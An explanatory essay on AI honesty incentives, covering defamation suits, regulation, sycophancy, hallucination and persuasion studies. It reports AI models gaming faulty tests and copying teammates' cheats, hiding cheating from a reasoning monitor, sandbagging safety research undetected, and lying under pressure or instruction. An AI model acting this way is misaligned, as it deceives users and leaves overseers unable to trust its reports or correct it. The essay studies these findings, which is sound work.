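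A court can hold a company responsible for false claims in its AI's output without deciding whether chatbots can assert. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, had falsely connected two publishers with scams. A Munich court held that an AI's opinion comes from an algorithm, not from anyone's conviction, but it still treated the claims as Google's own statements and barred Google from spreading them. This comes close to the idea of proxy assertion. Google is appealing.

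### Suits for defamation

People have also taken legal action over false and damaging claims about themselves. The table draws mainly on a Taiwanese round-up, 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026). The Keene case comes from Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

| Dispute | Alleged false claim | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters and OpenAI | A radio host embezzled money from a gun-rights group | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
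| Robby Starbuck and Meta | An activist took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | They settled in August 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck and Google | The same activist committed sexual assault | Continuing |
| Wolf River Electric and Google | A state attorney general was suing the company | Continuing in a state court |
| James Keene and Google | A former FBI operative was serving life for murder | Continuing |
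| Brian Hood and OpenAI | A mayor went to prison over a bribery scandal that he had in fact exposed | Hood never sued |

None of these disputes has ended in a judgment against an AI company. Walters lost partly because the journalist who received the false claim hadn't believed it, and partly because Walters couldn't show that OpenAI had been negligent or that the claim had done any harm.

Starbuck has got further. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit, without deciding whether Google was liable. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its AI, and says the chatbot told him so. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Adams thought it too early to rule out that the AI could examine its own programming. Starbuck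 is therefore relying on statements from the same chatbot he accuses of spreading lies.

US law shields websites from liability for much of what their users post. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, says this shield does not cover AI-generated content. Some plaintiffs must still prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) explains that this test concerns the company's knowledge, not the AI's. A company therefore faces more legal risk once somebody has complained. Keene alleges that Google's false claims continued into late September 2026, long after he had told the company they were wrong.

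### The federal inquiry

A regulator can act even when no victim would bother to sue. The US Federal Trade Commission, which deals with unfair and deceptive business practices, began an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026. By October it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies.

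These are demands for information, not penalties, and they concern how the companies run and describe their products more than whether any particular answer was true. But Anthropic has said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models, so a sanction on the company could eventually affect what its models tell people.

### Who pays, how surely and how soon?

A speaker has a reason to be honest if it would lose more by lying than it would gain. When an AI speaker misleads people, any penalty falls on the company behind it rather than on the AI, and the company is penalized only sometimes and usually after a delay.

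Moffatt's case shows how weak compensation can be as a deterrent. Suppose Air Canada gained 650.88 dollars from every customer its chatbot misled and had to pay 812.02 to each one who won a claim. Leaving the chatbot uncorrected would be profitable unless more than 80% of those customers went to a tribunal and won. Few people would do that for a few hundred dollars. The award alone would therefore not have deterred a company that wanted its chatbot to mislead customers. Nothing suggests that Air Canada wanted this, and the bad publicity may have hurt it more than the award did.

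Moffatt waited fifteen months for the decision. Starbuck is suing over claims produced by Bard, a Google model that Gemini has since replaced. Even if he wins, the model that produced them will be out of use.

The penalty also depends on whether somebody suffers harm, finds out and can prove the company was at fault, whereas the car dealer's penalty rises as soon as he exaggerates a car's mileage. A company could protect itself without making its product more accurate by warning users not to rely on it, since a claim that nobody believes does little damage.

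Sometimes it is hard to say which human should be held responsible. HIIG's *The AI agent that bit back* discusses the Shambaugh case, in which an AI agent published a defamatory post that no human had decided to publish, and suggests placing accountability at the level of system design. Delaware officials instead have a plan to give autonomously run firms legal personhood. Such a firm would have money of its own to lose, but this would make its AI more honest only if the risk of losing it affected the AI's behaviour. Owners might also put very little money into the firm and let it take the blame.

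### Is retraining a punishment?

A company can respond to a false answer by retraining the model, which means adjusting its internal numbers to make similar answers less likely. Retraining resembles punishment in that it follows the lie and discourages the next one, but punishment usually deters people because they expect to suffer for lying. Retraining takes nothing away from the conversation that contained the lie, which is already over, and the retrained model may have no record of it.

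Selection seems a better comparison. Sparrows that bluff with their bibs leave fewer offspring because other birds attack them, so bibs can stay roughly honest without any sparrow having to fear the consequences. Retraining can change a model in a similar way. (A model might also have learned from its training text that companies correct lies, and behave well for that reason, though perhaps only when someone seems to be checking.)

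Selection favours any behaviour that escapes the penalty, which may be honesty or lying in ways that are harder to catch. Suppose a model tells 50 clumsy lies, of which the company catches 80%, and 50 subtle ones, of which it catches 10%. If retraining prevents one similar lie for each lie caught, 10 clumsy lies and 45 subtle ones will remain. The model then tells 55 lies instead of 100, but the company catches only about 23% of them, down from 45%.

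*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites experiments by Baker and colleagues on models that cheated at coding tasks. When the researchers trained the models against a monitor that read their written reasoning, those under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it.

### When agents see each other cheat

AI agents increasingly work in teams, so they could in principle enforce honesty among themselves. Vaid's 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, give little reason to expect that they will. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents were told to report any task they couldn't complete, and not to write code just to pass the test. Agents in teams could read a record of each other's code, in which the code was usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

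Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then had an AI reviewer judge the submissions, and it rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who saw the results went on to cheat. In another experiment, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat.

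Rejection may have been a weak deterrent because honesty brought no better result. In most of the experiments, the labels were automatic, so honest code that failed the faulty test was also marked "rejected". Vaid points out that the record also showed agents how to pass the test. The note about the penalty didn't specify anything an agent would lose, so it may have worked more as a reminder of the rules than as a threat.

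Warnings, the agents' nearest equivalent to gossip, worked better. When the record had no labels, a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18. In a separate experiment with one cheat in view, two warnings cut it from 61 in 80 to 2. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The cheating also seemed to depend more on the conversation than on the model, whose weights never changed. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated if the first problem's record had shown an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. Ending a conversation can therefore remove a bad influence, but it also removes anything the agent might have learned from a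 sanction.

These agents broke a rule about code, which isn't quite the same as lying to a listener, but code that passes a test by cheating misleads anyone who relies on the result. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival did. Claude had no more to lose than the other models in these experiments, so fear of a penalty can't explain the difference. Vaid suggests that the way the companies trained the models may partly explain it.

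## Does an AI speaker want what its listeners want?

People tell the truth partly because they fear a penalty, but also because they like to help, want others to think well of them, or need to agree on a plan. An AI speaker could be honest for similar reasons, but it wouldn't have inherited them from ancestors who foraged together. If a language model has anything like a motive, that motive comes from its training or instructions.

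### From text to ratings

A company trains a language model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, a program feeds the model a passage of text and hides the next word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual word slightly more probable, whether or not that word would benefit a listener. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly.

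In the second stage, post-training, the company turns the model into something people can talk to. Human raters compare several answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the first model so its answers get higher predicted ratings. It can also automate the rating, for example by running code the model writes to see if it works, or by having another model grade answers against written rules.

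### Are ratings like status?

Ratings reward a model somewhat as status or friendship rewards a speaker in Dessalles's theory. Answers that raters like become more common, so listeners' approval shapes how the model talks.

But training could give a model habits that win approval without making it want approval, just as a sparrow's bib can be honest without the sparrow fearing punishment. The model would keep those habits when nobody was rating it. Training might instead produce a model that aims for high ratings, which would be closer to a person seeking status. We can't tell from the ratings alone which has happened.

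Raters may also be worse at catching errors than the listeners Dessalles describes, who can gain status by exposing a false story. A rater working alone has no audience to impress, and may know less about the subject than the model does. Suppose that a rater prefers a confident answer to "I don't know" unless he notices a mistake, and that he notices 40% of mistakes. If the model's guesses are right only 30% of the time, a guess still wins

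0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%

of the comparisons. Training on these ratings would teach the model to bluff. Real raters do seem to have this weakness. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit the preference.

### Flattery

Ratings can also encourage sycophancy, an AI speaker's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models with requests for personal advice. On general questions, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster, and the models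 sided with the poster in 51% of them.

They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the second, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed either to justify their behaviour or to condemn it. In this second experiment, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

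The second experiment compares flattery with condemnation, so some participants may have disliked the critical version because it was unfair to them. The first experiment mostly avoids this problem because its critical answers matched the forum's verdict. People still rated the flattering answers 9% higher. Participants also called the flattering AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one, so they weren't knowingly choosing a comforting answer over a true one.

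This weakens the idea that a company and its users share an interest in honest answers. A company needs its users to come back, and these users were keener to return to the flattering AI. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. That could change if users learned to recognise sycophancy, since people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

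### Exams that reward guessing

A model can also mislead people by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, show that pretraining would produce such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. A model can learn spelling from its regular patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name to a birthday. The argument uses an idea from Alan Turing: if many facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.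 A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would be bad at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards.

Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests that companies use to compare models discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". If a company's model admits ignorance, it will therefore rank below a rival's equally capable model that always guesses.

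They propose stating a confidence level, *t*, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right, *p*, satisfies

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must be above 0.75, the same threshold as for the listeners among Knight's chimpanzees. A test scored in this way gives the speaker a reason to answer only when the listener would do well to listen. However, it works only on questions whose answers the examiners already know.

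More recent models still guess without warning. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers that didn't. Users therefore have good reason to take expressed doubt seriously, but its absence isn't very reassuring.

### Mistakes and lies

If a model gives the wrong birthday because it has no better information, it is inaccurate but not lying. Many tests of truthfulness don't distinguish between the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate them by recording a model's answer under neutral conditions and then pressuring it to give a different one. A model that contradicts its earlier answer counts as dishonest, whether or not that answer was right.

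The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples covering six kinds of pressure, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). In one kind, the instructions privately give the model some facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. In another, the researchers test whether the model will stand by a falsehood it has already produced.

Ren and colleagues found that the larger models of early 2025 were more accurate than smaller ones but not more honest. They also found that leading models often lied under pressure, even though most scored well on ordinary truthfulness tests. So we can't assume that a model will become more honest as it learns more.

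Much of this lying happens because the model is following instructions. An AI speaker often has two listeners, the business that writes its instructions and the customer who reads its answers, and their interests may conflict. A model that lies to a customer because the business told it to may be very cooperative with the business when it should be cooperating with the customer.

### Writing down the motive

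Companies also try to give their models better aims than pleasing the listener. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the company's aim for its Claude models to be very helpful while also being honest and caring about the world. The blogger thezvi lists the constitution's honesty standards in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Claude should be truthful, open and forthcoming, express only as much confidence as it has reason for, and not deceive or manipulate people. Anthropic set these standards partly because, as AI becomes more influential, it matters more that people can trust what Claude tells them.

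Some of the rules deal with flattery. According to passages in *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" and shouldn't give deliberately vague answers to placate people. With a grieving user, Claude may choose which true things to emphasise, but it shouldn't deceive them. An unofficial summary, *Claude’s Constitution*, adds that Claude's helpfulness should come from care for people, not a drive to please. Such care is close to the motive that Tomasello thinks made human language possible.

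OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first, and OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, usually guided by their instructions. A user who asks for feedback on a bad business plan may hope for praise but value the truth, so a model has to consider more than what would please him.

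Written rules can correct for raters' tastes, because a grader applying them can mark down a flattering answer that a user would have liked. But this works only if the grader notices the dishonesty. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

### Playing Sally's game

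Games with fixed payoffs give a more direct test, because researchers know exactly what the speaker would gain by misleading the listener. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the game Sally and Rayco played earlier. They gave the model a number between 0 and 1 in place of Sally's ability, and instructions under which its payoff was highest if the receiver's estimate exceeded that number by a fixed bias, *b*.

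In theory, only vague messages can remain credible under this conflict. The table compares the most informative equilibrium with the average for seven of the models. The eighth is excluded because it broke the format rules too often. Complete honesty scores 100%, and babbling scores 0%.

| Bias, *b* | Messages possible in theory | Information revealed in theory | Information revealed by the models |
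|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The models typically reported the true number plus their bias. If the number was 0.40 and the bias was 0.12, they would report 0.52. The report is false, but a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true number. Instructions to be honest or to maximise the payoff made almost no difference.

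Cai and Wang found that people also reveal more in this game than the theory allows. The models' near-complete disclosure looks more extreme, but the study had no human players, so we can't tell from it how large the difference is.

The disclosure may not reflect a preference for honesty either. The researchers estimated how a receiver would respond after learning what each model's messages usually meant. With a bias of 0.12, a transparent sender facing this receiver loses 0.0144 on average, while one who uses the two vague messages loses about 0.050, so full disclosure was the better strategy. Some models could work out the vague messages when told how many there should be, and Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range at least 84% of the time. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the models are honest, since nobody has seen what they would do in this game if vagueness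 were the better strategy.

### Experts who cheat

Models have done much worse when cheating is profitable. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used a game about experts, such as car mechanics, whose customers can't judge what they need. Each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the expert knows which. A thorough repair fixes both kinds and costs the expert 6. A cheap one costs 2 but fixes only small problems. Unless the rules prevent it, an expert can do the cheap repair and charge for the thorough one.

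Erlei had people play the game with each other, and had copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet do the same. The model was less honest than people in this game. When experts weren't obliged to fix the problem, the copies playing experts consistently planned to cheat. Markets among people worked better, partly because many human experts cared how their customers fared.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reports a similar result with a later model, GPT-5.1. In single encounters without any rules, experts with no stated goal always planned to do the cheap repair and charge the high price. In 16-round markets, most of the cheating continued even when the AI customers could recognise an expert who had cheated them, because they kept returning if the price was low enough.

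But when Erlei and Meub added one sentence telling the experts to care only about fairness, or to maximise the two players' total payoff, the experts almost never left a big problem unfixed. The experts who cheated had also received an unusual instruction to act as a participant and find a strategy for the game, which may have encouraged them to treat cheating as part of playing well.

Being able to set an expert's goal could even be an advantage. In another of Erlei's experiments, human experts could hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal. When customers could see the goal, experts who chose to maximise the total payoff attracted far more business than selfish ones, and the market became much more efficient. When the goal was hidden, the improvement disappeared. Nobody can show customers a human mechanic's motives like this. But the experimenter guaranteed that the displayed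 goal was the real one, whereas a company's announcement about its own model is just another signal that is easy to fake.

### Promises and plans

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would keep their word. Each model learned what every player in a game, including itself, had publicly announced, and then privately chose what to do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. Charness's students also broke most of their promises in the prisoner's dilemma, but mostly kept them in the stag hunt.

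The comparison is rough because the researchers assigned the announcements to the models, and a person might not feel bound by a promise that somebody else made in her name. Some of the broken promises also left the group no worse off.

When models write their own messages, talk can help them coordinate. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play ten-round games, including a stag hunt, with and without a one-sentence message before each round. Without messages, the players changed their choice between rounds 64% of the time, often switching back and forth together. With messages, they changed it 19% of the time, cooperated more and earned more. The messages may have helped partly by steadying each model's own choices, so the improvement doesn't prove that the players understood each other's plans.

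There is no single answer to whether models are more truthful than people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a game in which a manufacturer tells a supplier how much demand it expects. When the true forecast rose by 100, one model raised the forecast it reported by 99 and another by only 39. Models also aren't always more selfish than people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 was fairer than people when deciding how to divide money with another player.

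### Does a chatbot mean to tell anyone anything?

A person who points out a leopard usually wants someone to know about it and to realise that she is telling them. Philosophers call this a communicative intention. If Mallory is right that a chatbot's outputs are meaningless, the chatbot has no such intention. The way these systems are trained gives this view some support, since a model can learn to continue text without having anyone to communicate with. The broken promises also fit this view. Shi and colleagues found that in most models the written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise, which looks more like choosing the best payoff than planning to deceive.

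Williams and Bayne's more open view also has some support, because some models can work out what a listener wants. In the game about the hidden number, the more advanced models correctly identified both the receiver's ideal outcome and their own in 41 of 45 tests. If an intention is whatever leads a speaker to choose words for their effect on a listener, a model that uses this knowledge to choose its words may have one. But training could also lead a model to produce words that suit the listener without intending to. Researchers face much the same difficulty in interpreting bonobos' pointing.

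Joint goals, in Tomasello's sense, are harder to find. A programmer and an AI agent repairing a program together may seem to share one, and the agent may keep track of what the programmer is trying to do. Toddlers give stronger evidence of a joint goal when they try to bring back an adult who has stopped playing with them. A chatbot normally does nothing when its user stops replying, but this is weak evidence about the model, because the software usually runs the model only when a new message arrives.

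A stronger reason for doubt is that other people can easily replace an AI's goal. A hunter cares about his partner because he would go hungry alone, and a stranger can't remove that concern with a sentence. Erlei and Meub made a cheating AI expert fair by changing its instructions, and a business could do the reverse without its customers seeing the change.

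## Do human checks on speakers work when the speaker is an AI?

Customers who can't see a chatbot's instructions have to judge it as they would a stranger, by what it says and how it says it. People take a careful answer as a sign that the speaker made an effort, and a fluent one as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. They also notice whether the speaker is consistent, has been right before, and talks like a member of their own group.

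Most of these cues are informative because people find them hard to fake. Learning to talk like a doctor takes years, and picking up a local dialect usually takes a childhood. A language model can imitate either in seconds. It can also make a long lie harder to catch. In an earlier example, each detail of a false story had a 10% chance of contradicting what listeners knew, so they caught a story with ten details about 65% of the time. If a well-informed AI cut that chance to 2%, they would catch the story only about 18% of the time.

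A track record is harder to fake, but listeners can use it only if they find out when the speaker was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each discussion, they came to trust the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

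People's trust started high and fell only when they saw mistakes, which largely fits Levine's idea that people believe by default. They also trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% versus 65%).

### Cover letters that take no effort

The best evidence on what happens when a cue becomes easy to produce concerns effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any clue about which applicants are good is valuable.

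A proposal can be a costly signal even though it consists of words. Suppose that a proposal tailored to the job raises a worker's expected earnings by $2. Writing it takes $1 worth of effort for a good programmer, who quickly understands the job, and $3 worth for a weak one. Only the good programmer will tailor the proposal, so an employer can learn from the tailoring even without believing anything the proposal says. Once an AI can write it, tailoring is worthwhile for both programmers.

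Galdin and Silbert examined about 61,000 programming jobs from 2021 to mid-2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. To measure how well workers tailored their proposals to the job, they had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal they scored, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job description. Each answer earned 0, 1 or 2 points, and the five questions about tailoring counted double. Proposals that a worker had copied almost word for word from another application got no points for tailoring. The researchers then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

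Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a given worker wrote better proposals when she spent longer on them, although workers spent only a minute and a half on average. Hired workers who had spent longer on their proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The table compares this period with the months from March 2024, after the site had introduced its own AI writing tool. Each price cut is the amount a worker would have to take off her price to gain the same advantage as she would from a proposal or reputation one standard deviation better.

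| | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score, out of 18 | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that matches a better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut that matches a better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Did better proposals predict five-star work? | Yes | No |

The proposals' scores varied more than before, but a high score no longer meant that the worker had made an effort. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Employers seem to have noticed, since they gave less weight to proposals and more to reputation.

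Employers therefore protected themselves fairly well, and the main losers were probably good workers who could no longer stand out. To estimate these workers' loss, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost work when employers relied more on price. Employers lost almost nothing overall, because they paid less for the weaker workers.

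These hiring figures come from a simulation, and the real change was probably smaller because proposals kept more than half their value to employers. Using data from the same site, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the link between tailoring and employers' replies weakened by 51%. They found no evidence of a change in overall hiring or wages. The hiring result is compatible with the simulation, in which employers filled nearly as many jobs but chose different people. The wage result fits less well, because simulated wages fell by 5%.

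Bo Cowgill and others ran experiments in other settings, described by Columbia Business School, in which AI also reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4% to 9%.

### Telling people from machines

Listeners could discount AI-written words if they could recognise them, but most people can't. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman (2023) asked people to guess whether a person or an AI had written personal profiles. They were right only 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance. They looked for signs of human writing such as contractions and mentions of family, which a model can easily add.

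Talking with a speaker doesn't reliably show whether it is a person or an AI. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI, then decide which was which. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a humanlike character.

Practice can help a lot, however. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used AI for writing to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or an AI. The majority verdict was wrong about only one. People don't seem to improve this much at detecting lies, perhaps because liars don't have habits of style nearly as recognisable as those models had at the time. Newer models may have fewer such habits. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, lists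 passing as human in extended conversations among AI's recent achievements.

A reader who recognizes AI writing still doesn't know whether it is true, because a careful person may have used a model to tidy up an honest report. People can also write lies without a model's help.

### Out-arguing the experts

An AI that can pass for a person may also be better than a person at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had time to prepare, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they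 did.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so without the limits, people read a new claim roughly every 23 seconds.

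The listeners were also bad at noticing which claims were false. Whether they thought a partner had lied or made things up had almost no connection with how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Epistemic vigilance gave these listeners little protection, but they had little reason to use it, since they lost nothing by being wrong about a policy.

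But a speaker can change someone's mind without deceiving them. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deceit to avoid that inspection. A listener who never changed her mind would be safe from lies, but she would learn nothing from honest speakers either. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy theories, suggests that people respond to reasons. An AI reduced belief in conspiracies much less when its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned counterarguments. Removing its instruction to persuade, while still letting it give relevant facts, did not detectably weaken the reduction in belief.

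Together, the two studies suggest that people want evidence but often can't tell during a conversation whether it is real. That is dangerous when a speaker can invent evidence as easily as report it.

The effects on opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared too.

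### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Most people don't use chatbots to have their politics challenged, so an AI with a hidden purpose would have to work its arguments into conversations about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of persuasion on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

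The hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open debate.

This is reassuring about political influence, but it isn't good evidence that people noticed the hidden arguments and resisted them. If the policy rarely came up, they may have seen few arguments. A covert speaker might have more influence on subjects that users raise themselves, such as which medicine to take or which car to buy.

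AI's influence outside experiments also seems limited so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion having worked in the real world, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies can use it. One obstacle may be that people dislike obvious attempts to change their minds. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the US and UK found political outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it tried to persuade them. This caution depends on recognising the speaker's motive, which a covert speaker tries to hide.

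### Warnings and open sources

A warning can help people recognise that an AI may be trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut how much the AI changed participants' political opinions by about half. It did not noticeably reduce their general trust in AI. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no detectable difference.

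Warnings don't always have this effect. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Perhaps people appropriately discounted one-sided political arguments but still accepted good evidence. But the warnings also differed, since only Orchinik and Rand's mentioned selective information. Just labelling a message as AI-written may do little, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

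Listeners who can check particular claims can do more than become cautious. The clearest evidence that checking helps comes from the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which people learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they saw the right answers. An AI that links to its sources makes some checking possible, but readers still have to open the sources and see whether they support the claim, which nobody in the experiment had to do.

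Suppose that an AI makes 37 claims, four of which are false, and that a reader checks three at random. She has only a 30% chance of finding a false one. If ten readers each do the same and share what they find, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one. But this works only if they all received the same claims, and an AI can tell each of them something different. Readers of a newspaper's printed edition all see the same claims, so they can more easily expose its errors together.

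Slowing the AI down would also help, since a listener can consider 12 claims more carefully than 37. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a slower, briefer AI was less persuasive. But it would also have been less persuasive when it was telling the truth.

### Names, tests and audits

Verified identity would bring back some of the penalty for lying, because a speaker with a lasting name has a reputation to lose. Reputation became more valuable on Freelancer.com, which suggests that people turn to track records when words become less informative. But Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and everything else employers could observe about workers, apart from their price and proposal, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Most applicants in the later period had also never won a job on the site, so a system that relied on reputation would make it hard for good newcomers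 to get started.

Verifying identity also shows only who is responsible for a message. A verified person can still send an AI-written lie, although she has more to lose if somebody exposes it.

Employers could instead ask for something that AI can't produce for the applicant. Galdin and Silbert suggest better screening, or short trial contracts that let employers see how well people work. This is like a sparrow testing a rival's bib by starting a fight. A trial is more reliable than a letter but takes more time, so an employer with 60 applicants can try out only a few.

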